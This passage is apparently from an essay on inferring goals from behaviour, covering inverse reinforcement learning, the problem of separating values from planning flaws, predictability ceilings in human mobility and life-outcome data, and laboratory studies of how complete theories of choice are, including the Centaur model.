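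They tested the model on people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook soup together. A model that assumes random errors predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many other people's games, although it adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. But the reward has to be specified beforehand. If the walker takes route A because of a bakery on the way, the model predicts the same walks and counts the detour as an error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that models of this kind assume a fixed policy, so they don't cover someone who is still discovering the shorter route.

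Mistakes can also reveal a goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice between two prizes next to a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize is worth more, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the more valuable prize. This departure from rational behaviour is a mistake, but its direction depends on which prize the person wants.

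### Using the same planner across many tasks

Another reply is that people don't plan in a completely new way for every task. If an observer assumes one planner for many similar tasks, a planner tailored to a single record no longer fits. But the reversed pair still fits, because someone who always does the worst thing according to reversed rewards behaves the same in every task as someone who always does the best thing according to the true rewards.

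Shah and his co-authors therefore added an assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. They simulated agents with various biases on small grids, trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, and used the network to infer rewards. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it.

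When the network learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, that figure averaged 2.6%. It averaged 86.4% when the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and 89.5% when it learned from tasks with known rewards. Yet on new grids with the walls moved, the network trained from scratch predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the one that first learned to imitate an optimal agent. Choosing between these two by their residuals would therefore have favoured the network whose inferred goals were almost useless.

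*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also recommends tasks with known rewards. Hershberger's experiment fits this recommendation because he kept the chicks hungry and could assume they wanted food. Engineers may know the reward they used to train an AI system, but they can't assume that the system now pursues it.

### Changing the situation

Most recent results on identifying rewards assume that the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even then, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus that the agent gets on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the exponential model for some choice of reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence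 that the model is right.

Changing the environment helps a good deal. If savings paid off at once instead of a month later, the first saver would gain 14 points by saving and would usually save, while the second would lose 1 point by saving and would usually spend. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward. Its method chooses the environments that would reveal most about what is still uncertain, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But it assumes that the demonstrator follows the exponential formula with a known amount of noise. If that is wrong, the guarantees weaken in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short.

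An investigator can also change what a person notices. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot draws a demonstrator's attention to features that earlier demonstrations left unclear, then collects new demonstrations. The person's behavior should change afterwards if they were only inattentive, but not if they don't care. An investigator could try this with the saver by sending a monthly reminder of what the spending costs.

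The reminder might also change what the saver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this problem for advertising and more extreme kinds of manipulation. Whether an intervention corrects a mistake or overrides a preference depends on the planner and reward the investigator first assumed. Their theorem already covers interventions, because π includes what the agent would do in every situation, including those an investigator creates. Interventions can rule out rewards once the investigator has assumed a planner, but they can't justify the choice of planner.

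### Looking inside

Two systems with the same behaviour can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win his money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge her chances from his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

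An investigator who could read Alice's algorithm might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. That would suggest she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below half, she presumably wants to lose. Her call alone can't provide this evidence. But the investigator has to know that the quantity in the algorithm represents her chance of winning. A program might have a label for it, though the label could be wrong, and a brain or a neural network has no labels.

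### What claim 3 has to assume

The theorem is less of a problem for measuring goal-directedness than for finding out what someone truly values. A mouse that runs to cheese might love cheese and plan well, or it might hate cheese but always do what it likes least. In both cases, it learns to step the other way when an investigator reverses the controls. The mouse gets what it wants only in the first case, but its behaviour works to bring about the same outcome in both, which is all goal-directedness means here.

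Claim 3 still needs at least two assumptions. The first, which MEG also needs, is a list of outcomes that may count as goals, fixed before anyone looks at the residual. The second is a limited range of flaws, with some idea of how common each is and how consistent they are across tasks. Without this second assumption, an investigator could explain any regular departure as a flaw. The evidence for both assumptions has to come from outside the data, such as from the biology of hunger, tasks in which the goal is already known, or the system's internal workings.

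An investigator might assume that the robot plans short routes on a map that may contain errors. The investigator corrects the map, and if the Friday trips along the canal stop, they were a mistake. If they continue, the investigator can move the charging point that stands beside the canal. Suppose the Friday route moves with it, even when the robot has to find a new way there. Someone could still call this a flaw, a tendency to plan badly when a charging point is near, and no further trips would prove them wrong. Calling it a flaw doesn't change the measurement of goal-directedness, because the robot's behaviour works to get it to the charging point either way. The distinction does matter to an engineer who has to decide whether to repair the robot's planning or change its goal.

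## How predictable people are in records of their movements and lives

Researchers can rarely test people the way an engineer can test a robot, by correcting its map or moving its charging point to see whether its habits change. But phone companies and governments keep records of what millions of people have done. These records give some idea of how large the residual is for ordinary human behaviour, and how much it shrinks when the predictor has more information.

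### How phone records led to a figure of 93%

In 2010 the network scientists Chaoming Song, Zehui Qu, Nicholas Blumm and Albert-László Barabási analysed three months of billing records from a mobile phone company. Whenever someone used a phone, the company recorded the nearest tower, which locates the phone to within an area of about 3 square kilometres. From about 10 million people, the team chose 50,000 who had visited more than two locations and used their phone at least once every two hours on average. They asked how well the best possible predictor could guess each person's tower in the next hour from the towers in all earlier hours.

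Even for these frequent users, about 70% of the hours typically had no call and therefore no location, so the team estimated what the entropy would have been with a complete record. They tested the method on 100 people whose location they knew for every hour, and it worked well as long as fewer than 80% of the hours were missing. They dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps, which left 45,000.

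To estimate entropy, they used a method from data compression. For each position in the record, it finds the shortest run of places starting there that has not occurred earlier. In a repetitive life these runs are long, because one has to read a long way before anything new turns up. If Λᵢ is the length of the run that starts at position i in a record of n entries, the entropy is roughly

S ≈ n log₂ n / ΣΛᵢ.

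Teixeira, Almeida and Viana (2021), in *Understanding routine impact on the predictability estimation of human mobility*, work through the record H W H W S H W H W R, where H might be home and W work. The run lengths are 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 23, so the estimate is 10 × 3.32 / 23, or 1.44 bits per entry. Counting only how often each place occurs gives 1.72 bits. Ten entries are far too few for a reliable figure, but the example shows how repeated sequences lower the estimate.

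For a typical phone user, Song and colleagues found an entropy of 0.8 bits per hour. If the same person had chosen at random among all the places they visited, it would have been about 6 bits, which corresponds to 64 equally likely places. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the entropy into a predictability ceiling. The ceiling P is the solution of

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1),

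where N is the number of places and H(P) is the entropy of a record of hits and misses with a hit rate of P. With N = 64 and P = 0.93, the first term is 0.366 bits and the second is 0.07 × 5.98, or 0.418. They add up to 0.784 bits, just under the measured 0.8, so the ceiling is very slightly below 93%.

The limit is 93% because Fano's formula gives the highest accuracy compatible with the entropy. This may seem too high, since 0.8 bits is also the uncertainty of choosing between 1.74 equally likely places, and a guesser facing that choice every hour would be right only 57% of the time. The 93% limit corresponds to a case where guesses miss in only 7% of the hours, and in those hours the person is equally likely to be in any of the 63 other places. If the misses are less scattered, the best possible accuracy is lower.

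The ceilings varied surprisingly little. Nobody's was under 80%, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten. The team made no forecasts, but they calculated that a person was at their usual tower for that hour of the week about 70% of the time. The share rose to 90% at night and was lowest around lunch and between 6 and 7 p.m.

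Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows*, went further and quoted Barabási as saying that "spontaneous individuals are largely absent from the population". In the same release, he defines predictability much more narrowly, as the probability of foreseeing where someone will be in the next hour from their previous movements. The release also describes the users as randomly chosen, though the team had selected people who used their phones often. An area of 3 square kilometres can contain someone's home, office and favourite restaurants, and a correct guess of the tower gives no information about what the person is doing there.

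The hourly pattern is hard to reconcile with claim 1, that a large residual marks a goal-directed system. Together they would imply that people pursue goals mainly at lunchtime and on the way home. But someone who goes to the same job every morning to pay the rent is pursuing a goal, even though their residual is small.

### Changing the question changes the ceiling

In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (2014), Smith, Wieser and colleagues pointed out that Fano's formula spreads the probability of a miss over all the other places, including those the person could not reach in time. They replaced N with the largest number of different places that the person had ever gone to directly from any one place. With an entropy of 0.8 bits and 64 places, this lowers the ceiling on predictability from 93% to about 90% if the new N is ten, and to 76% if it is two.

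They applied both formulas to GPS records from 42 people. For areas of 2.5 square kilometres and one-hour steps, roughly the scale of the phone study, the original formula gave 81% and the new one 74%. Most of the drop from 93% to 81% is probably because their records covered only journeys and left out the long hours people spend at home.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2018), in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, showed that the limit on how accurately people's movements can be predicted depends on what is being predicted. They followed 454 students at the Technical University of Denmark, whose phones recorded their location every 15 minutes. The limit was about 95% for predicting which 50-metre-wide square on a map a student would be in 15 minutes later, but 68% for predicting which place the student would go to next.

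Predicting location in 15-minute steps is easy because people mostly stay where they are. A model that had learned how often each student moved from one square to another was right about 70% of the time. A rule that always predicted no movement did about as well, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated across students. Another analysis of phone data from the same Danish project used hourly steps and squares about the size of the area a phone tower covers. Predicting no movement was right 88% of the time in that analysis, where the upper limit on accuracy was 95.5%.

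| Study | What the predictor has to guess | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Phone tower in the next hour | 93% |
| Smith and colleagues, original formula | 2.5 km² area in the next hour of a journey | 81% |
| Smith and colleagues, new formula | The same | 74% |
| Smith and colleagues, new formula | 600 m² area in the next hour of a journey (7 people) | 23% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | 50-metre square 15 minutes later | 95% |
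| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place visited | 68% |

(Cuttone and colleagues quote 81–85% as Smith and colleagues' refined limit, but those figures come from the original formula.)

Larger areas generally make a person's location easier to predict, and longer time steps make it harder because the person has more time to leave. A Danish student therefore has a residual of at least 5% when the task is to predict where they will be in the next quarter of an hour, and at least 32% when it is to predict the next place they will go. A comparison between the student and a robot would have to use the same task for both. Even then, a robot that never parks would look less predictable than one that spends the night in a depot.

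### Predictors that beat the ceiling

Smith and colleagues argue that the original ceiling is too high. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, argue that the usual method can also underestimate it, because some predictors exceed it. They estimated ceilings of 50%, 65% and 43% for three sets of location records, but the best neural networks they trained on the same records reached 72%, 72% and 66%. They also cite an earlier study that estimated a ceiling of 88% and then reached 91% with a simple model that used only the current location.

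Teixeira and colleagues reply that the ceiling holds only if a person's habits stay the same throughout the record and the predictor is general rather than tailored to a particular dataset. A neural network trained on the data does not meet the second condition.

This explains why the method guarantees nothing about neural networks, but it doesn't make the figures valid limits on prediction. If the entropy were exactly right, no predictor that had only the person's past movements could beat the limit on average. Either the networks had learned from other data, such as other people's movements, or the estimated entropy was too high. Kulkarni and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that places far apart in a record are still statistically related, and they think the compression method misses much of this structure. A check-up at the same clinic every six months would be an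 example. Crutchfield and Feldman described the same error more generally, as an observer with too little memory mistaking structure for randomness.

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, recommend using ceilings to judge whether a prediction method is worth improving. They reason that if the best method is already close to the ceiling, more work on it will bring little. That is sensible advice when the ceiling is right and the data are fixed. But the remaining errors aren't necessarily random, because a different kind of data may still explain them.

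### Routine and novelty

A predictor that chooses among places a person has already visited must fail whenever the person goes somewhere new. Cuttone and colleagues found that between 20% and 25% of the students' moves were to places they had not visited before during the study, and that they never returned to about 70% of the places they visited. The students went to about four new places a week, and the rate did not fall as the months went by.

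Teixeira and colleagues therefore split every record into novelty, which is first visits, and routine, which is all later visits, including a second visit to a place the person never sees again. To measure how unpredictable the routine is, they compare the record with an artificial one that has the same length and number of first visits, but in which all remaining visits are to a single place. For example, the record C A B A B A C B D A E has five first visits and six returns. The artificial version keeps the first visits and replaces the returns with six visits to A. Any difference in predictability between the two records must come from the routine.

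They applied this to GPS records from 67 people and to two weeks of phone records from 3,349 people in China. The routine lowered predictability for the next time step by an average of 2.6 percentage points in the GPS records and 13 in the phone records, and for the next place by 13.5 and 22.2 points. People are therefore somewhat unpredictable even among places they know. Much of this unpredictability comes from the order of visits. Someone who always goes from home to work to the shops is easier to predict than someone who visits the same three places equally often but in a changing order.

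Neither first visits nor changes in the order of familiar places correspond to purpose. A first visit could be for a job interview, or it could happen because someone fell asleep on a train. A change in order could mean that someone planned ahead and bought food before work, or that they forgot to buy it the night before. Cuttone and colleagues could partly predict when a student would go somewhere new, and the student's current location was the most useful single predictor. They suggest that people often reach new places through places like a central railway station. Claim 2 would count this kind of structure as a sign of goals, but an aimless tourist's movements would show it too.

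### Adding the time of day

Context can make the residual smaller. Poudyal, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility*, studied three social networks whose users "checked in" at places they visited. The ceiling on predictability was about 20% based only on how often a person had visited each place, and 40% when the order of visits was also taken into account. These figures are much lower than those from phone records, presumably in part because people at home rarely check in every hour.

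The researchers then divided the week into 168 hours and treated each hour separately. For one of the networks, the average ceiling now ranged between 50% and 85%. It was highest at about 4 or 5 in the morning and fell gradually from Monday to Friday. The ceiling stayed near 90% all week for people who had visited 10 to 20 places, but ranged between 50% and 80% for those who had visited more than 60.

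Some of this gain may not be real. Splitting a record into 168 parts leaves few visits in each part, and a short list of visits looks less varied than a long one. Poudyal and colleagues note that people are likely to visit only a few places in any one hour, and they found that the ceiling fell as they widened the time window, levelling off at about 24 hours. A test on new data would show how much of the apparent improvement comes from knowing the time.

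Cuttone and colleagues ran this kind of test with actual predictions, giving a model the student's current location, the time, recent calls and text messages, and the number of other phones nearby. It predicted the next place correctly less than 45% of the time, and a model with only the location and the hour of the week did practically as well.

Teixeira and colleagues report from earlier work that adding context does not always raise estimated predictability, even though extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse. This is likely because each extra detail divides the record into smaller groups, eventually leaving too few examples of each situation to learn from. Added information may therefore be relevant even if it doesn't shrink the residual.

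### Adding other people's movements

Much larger improvements came from data about other people. Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility*, used phone locations from about 2 million people in five US cities. One of their models used only a person's own history, and another used the movements of everyone in the city. A third combined them:

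combined = (1 − S) × own history + S × crowd.

Here S is the entropy of the person's past moves from their current location, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone has nearly always gone from the gym to the same café, S is low and the model relies on the person's own history. If they have gone from the gym to many places equally often, or have never been to the gym, it relies on the crowd's moves.

A prediction counted as correct if the true destination was among the model's top five guesses. The researchers sorted the test days by how much each day's sequence of places overlapped with days the model had already seen. They left out days with no overlap, most of which came from people staying in the same location. The results for Boston follow.

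| Overlap with earlier days | Own history | Crowd | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 46% | 38% |
| 40–60% | 64% | 56% | 71% |
| 80–100% | 99% | 87% | 92% |

On the least routine days, a predictor that used only the person's history missed 95% of the destinations, while one that used only where other people go from the same spot missed 54%. Many of the movements that looked almost completely unpredictable from a person's history therefore matched what other people do in the same situation. The predictor based on other people did best in areas with many shops, offices and other attractions, and around Boston's airport, where most people go on to a small number of places.

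Shared goals could explain this, since many people who leave an airport want a hotel. Geography could also explain it, if most roads lead downtown. The crowd model includes no explicit goals, but it can predict some of the behavior that goals would explain, much as chess networks trained on human games learn about forks and pins. An investigator who used it as the baseline predictor would find less evidence of goals in the residual than one who used only personal history, even though the people and their goals were the same.

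In a harsher test, Bontorin and colleagues trained the models on data from before 11 March 2020 and tested them on the following five months of the pandemic. In Boston, the accuracy of the personal-history model fell from 49% in the first month to 25% in the last, while the crowd model's fell only from 64% to 62%. Xu and colleagues note that large changes in predictability often coincide with changes in a system's environment or in how it is organised. The pandemic changed people's environment, but it probably also changed many people's aims. Someone who stopped going to a restaurant might still have wanted to go but found it closed, or might have wanted to avoid infection.

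### Predicting how lives turn out

Location records cover months and concern small decisions. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict larger outcomes years ahead. They organised the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed each family at the child's birth and several times up to age nine. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables on 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

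The competitors saw the outcomes for half of the families and used them to train their models. The organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes had been held back, using

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the best scored only about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one based on the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

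The teams used very different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families. Models that all predict grades close to the average will all be badly wrong about any child whose grades are far from it, so the shared errors could arise without a hidden pattern in the residuals.

Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out what the models had missed by interviewing 40 of the families at length. They also split the prediction error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the data and f(X) the prediction, then

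average squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (E[Y | X] − f(X))².

The first term is how much outcomes vary among families with identical data. The second is how far the model's prediction is from the best one the data allow. Training on more families or using a better method reduces the second term.

They call the first part irreducible, but it is irreducible only for these data. Some of it comes from events that had not yet happened when the children were nine. Some comes from things that the surveys could have asked about but didn't, or that they measured badly. Suppose a girl decides at 13 to become a doctor and starts to study hard. Her decision is one of the later events, and a survey at 14 could have recorded it. If a parent had suddenly fallen ill when she was 13, that would add to the same part. We can't tell from its size how much of it comes from decisions and how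 much from luck.

More detailed records help predict some outcomes. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) introduced life2vec, which treats a life like a text, with events from Danish registers as the words. These events include diagnoses, new jobs and changes of address. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on these sequences. When predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, life2vec was correct about 79% of the time.

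That figure comes from a test in which about half of the people had died, whereas few people of that age die within four years. Suppose 3% do, and the model correctly classifies 79% of those who die and 79% of those who survive. Of every 1,000 people, it would correctly identify about 24 of the 30 who die, but it would also wrongly predict the deaths of about 204 who survive. Only about one in ten of its predicted deaths would occur. The registers do help the model predict who will die, but even a model that scores well on a balanced test can leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

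### Acts, outcomes and missing reasons

Most of the outcomes in these studies are things that happen to people, such as eviction, job loss or early death, and hardly anyone aims for them. When they are hard to predict, it may be because people have little control over them. If people's efforts often fail, we would expect large residuals in outcomes. In Yudkowsky's ride to the airport, by contrast, the arrival was predictable even though the turns were not.

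School grades are closer to something people aim for, but the Challenge data contain no continuous record of what the children did between the ages of 9 and 15. If two girls both got better grades than the models predicted, their final grades wouldn't show that one had changed her habits to get into medical school and the other had moved to a school with easier marking.

Location data record what people do but not why. If someone drives to an unfamiliar suburb, the record is the same whether they were visiting a sick relative or took the wrong exit. Cuttone and colleagues suspect that accurate prediction will need sources such as email, calendars and class schedules, partly because people cancel plans and run late. Calendars would be especially useful for testing claim 3, which requires that a goal explain the residual's structure. An entry such as "hospital, 3 p.m." records an intended outcome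 before the trip. If such entries predicted destinations that a model of routine had missed, stated goals would explain part of the residual.

Even a calendar entry could reflect a habit, such as a weekly class that someone attends without much thought. Disruptions would help to distinguish habits from goals, as roadworks do for the delivery robot. If a strike closes a railway line and most commuters still reach the area of their usual phone tower by other means, they are probably doing more than repeating a routine. People who stay at home are harder to classify, because some may have given up on work for the day while others are working from home, and both groups look the same in a phone company's billing records.

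## Laboratory studies of what models of human choice fail to explain

Phone records never show someone facing exactly the same situation twice. In a laboratory, researchers can ask a person the same question several times, and if the answers differ, no theory that looks only at the question can predict them all. Say someone prefers lottery A to lottery B on 80% of occasions, independently each time. The best such theory always predicts A and is right 80% of the time. Researchers can estimate this ceiling from how often two answers to the same question disagree. If the chance of choosing A is p, the reversal rate is

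r = 2p(1 − p),

which is 32% when p is 80%. Psychologists call a predictability ceiling of this kind a noise ceiling.

People very often change their answer when they face the same choice again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had people choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one round picked at random. In one part, the same question came up three times without warning, with other questions in between, and 90% of people changed their answer to at least one question. In another part, people knew they would answer the same question three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers. Nearly all the changes came in questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

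Forgetfulness or a change of mood can't easily explain why someone would answer the same question differently within a minute. Of the participants who did, 79% said afterwards that they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge. Of all participants, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

Hedging can make sense if someone doesn't know how to value the lotteries. Suppose that by one valuation A is worth $10 to them and B $4, and by another A is worth $4 and B $10. If they judge each lottery by its worse valuation, both are worth $4. Choosing A in some rounds and B in others gives them a mixture worth more than $4 by both valuations.

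Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes people's preferences stay the same between consecutive questions. In a later survey of such experiments, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they add that people spent a long time on the first of the three answers and almost none on the others, as if carrying out a plan. They also accept that mistakes and changing preferences cause some reversals. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice twenty times at once, and a sizeable minority mixed their answers even when one option was better by any standard, such as a 70% rather than a 30% chance of a prize. Hedging can't justify this mixing, and some of these people did less of it after the researchers intervened.

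So part of what looks like noise in choice experiments comes from a goal that most theories had left out. This goal explains why the answers vary, and knowing about it helps predict who will pay for a coin toss. But it barely shrinks the residual, because we still can't predict whether the next answer will be A or B. A noise ceiling therefore doesn't separate purposeful from purposeless behaviour.

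### How complete a theory is

A theory can have a large residual because it is bad or because nobody could do much better. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, distinguish the two by defining a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is estimated with a lookup table, which predicts that people will answer each question as others have answered it on average. This works only if many people have answered every question.

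In the main example, 179 students in Zurich stated the guaranteed amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the value of each prize by its probability. Under prospect theory, people may distort the probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
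| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 95% of the error that any theory could remove (36.43 of 38.23 points). Of the 67.38 points of error that remain, a better theory of lotteries might explain 1.80 but could not explain the other 65.58. Judged only by the size of its residual, prospect theory would seem to have missed a great deal.

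The best-fitting version of prospect theory treats money almost exactly at face value, so most of its advantage must come from how it distorts probabilities. On the fitted curve, a 5% chance counts as about 10%, and a 50% chance as about 33%. The structure that expected utility theory failed to explain therefore seems to come from how people handle probabilities, and there is no sign that they wanted anything other than money.

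Nor are the 65.58 points pure noise. The lookup table gives everyone the same prediction, but people differ in how they feel about risk. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made a table for each group, the error fell to 55.45. (The comparison is rough, because this test used fewer people and lotteries.)

They also studied how people play simple games for the first time. Each of two players picks one of three actions, and a grid shows what every combination pays. The leading theory assumes that people reason a few steps about what their opponent will do. In these data, it always predicted the action that pays best on average against someone who picks at random. In one large set of games, its predictions were wrong 49% of the time. Guessing was wrong 66% of the time and a lookup table 41%, so the theory is 68% complete.

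Players might want a good result for both of them, a goal the theory could be missing. In one of the games, both get 80 if they choose the second action, but the theory predicts the third, which pays each only 60 if both choose it. If many people aimed for the joint result, the theory should be less complete in games like this. It was 67% complete in them, practically the same as in the other set. This is weak evidence because the two sets overlap, but it doesn't suggest that the theory is missing a wish to cooperate.

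High completeness counts in a theory's favour only if the theory could have fit poorly. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits patterns of behaviour that people might have shown but didn't. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that machine-learning algorithms generally achieve high completeness because they are flexible.

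*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter score that counts all the predictions a theory allows, weighted by their probability under the theory, instead of only the best-fitting one. The theory that "this person wants something or other" would score badly, because most of the goals it allows fit the person's behaviour poorly.

### Finding the structure in the residual

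Completeness shows how much predictable structure a theory misses but not what that structure is. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why looking at the theory's largest errors works badly as a way to find it in large datasets. As with the predictions of life outcomes, some of the squared error comes from variation that no theory using the same data could predict. With many different questions, this noise will be extreme in some of them, and those questions will have the largest errors.

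Their remedy, scientific regret minimization, is to train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on the same data and compare the theory with the network's predictions instead of with the choices. This works better once there is enough data that the network's errors distort the comparison less than the noise in the choices did. The researchers then look for a pattern in the largest differences between the theory and the network, add it to the theory, and repeat.

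They tried this on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide which of two groups a driverless car should kill. In their starting theory, every type of pedestrian had a value, and there were penalties for making the car swerve and for saving people who were crossing illegally. This theory predicted 75.6% of decisions in new data, and the neural network predicted 76.8%.

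The theory's largest error was in a dilemma that 649 people answered. According to the data, 99.4% of them chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 very similar dilemmas the share making that choice was between 11% and 26%. Agrawal and colleagues treat this result as noise, but so many independent choices are very unlikely to come out that way by chance, and a recording fault seems more likely. The network did not fit this result because it differed so much from the results for similar dilemmas, but it might fail to fit a genuine exception for the same reason.

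Comparing the theory with the network revealed a clearer pattern. When a car was heading for someone crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal, the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving often outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. The theory therefore predicted that people would sacrifice the human, but most people saved the human. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, and then added other principles, including one that favoured the young over the old. After four rounds, the theory matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%.

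New experiments confirmed three of the subtler patterns. When either a human or a dog had to be hit, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. They were more lenient towards children crossing illegally alone than towards children crossing with an adult, though only three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. When there was no crossing signal, people seemed to give women and athletes the benefit of the doubt more readily than men and large people.

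Much of this residual came from people's values. The theory already included saving human lives as a goal, but did not capture how firmly people put it ahead of other considerations. The benefit of the doubt looks more like a bias, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people more readily assume guilt in those they are less keen to save. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't tell from the choices alone which patterns are values and which are biases.

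### When the alternative changes the choice

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between two gambles in 9,831 different problems, over 30 times more than the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks that each had to obey the assumptions of a particular theory but were otherwise free to find the best version of it. The following figures show how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

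| Theory | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| No restrictions | 84.81% |
| Mixture of strategies | 84.15% |

The predictions improved most when the value of one gamble was allowed to depend on the other. In expected utility and prospect theory, a gamble is worth the same whatever the alternative is. People evidently don't choose that way. The prizes in the other gamble mattered more than its probabilities.

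The researchers compared the unrestricted network with expected utility theory and found that the two differed most on pairs where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and on pairs that set a likely loss against great uncertainty. They then built the mixture model, which blends two ways of valuing money and two ways of treating probabilities. One of the ways of valuing money gives losses extra weight, and one of the ways of treating probabilities exaggerates small chances. The blend depends on both gambles. For pairs with an obviously worse gamble, the model assumes that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one.

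People who choose an obviously worse gamble presumably aren't trying to win less money, so that part of the residual looks like inattention. The effect of the alternative gamble is harder to interpret. It could come from a goal the classic theories leave out, such as avoiding regret, since someone who wants to avoid regret cares about what the other gamble would have paid. Peterson and colleagues instead suggest that people use different strategies for different problems. None of the 21 existing theories they tested, some of which allow for context, did better than prospect theory.

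With only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the neural networks performed worse than human-devised theories. Researchers with those smaller datasets could easily have mistaken the effect of context for noise.

### Centaur

Most laboratories can't collect thousands of choice problems for every question they study. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur, a general predictor of human choices for use across many experiments. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and each of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping the original model fixed and adjusting only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the total.

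On participants left out of its training data, Centaur had an average surprisal of 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' models of the individual tasks. Centaur thus typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better in a slot-machine task with three options, although its training data had included such tasks only with two options or with more than three.

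*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* includes a case study that uses Centaur for scientific regret minimization. People chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. Given the records, DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the theory that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert in a tie. This theory scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest and found people choosing the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert had recommended it.

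They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts all experts equally, and the other gives each expert half the weight of the one ranked above. The new theory scored 71.7. Suppose that, of four experts, only the best likes product A and only the two worst like product B. Equal counting gives A 1 point and B 2. Halving the weights gives A 1 point and B 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.375. The theory favours A if the halving strategy has more than about 62% of the weight.

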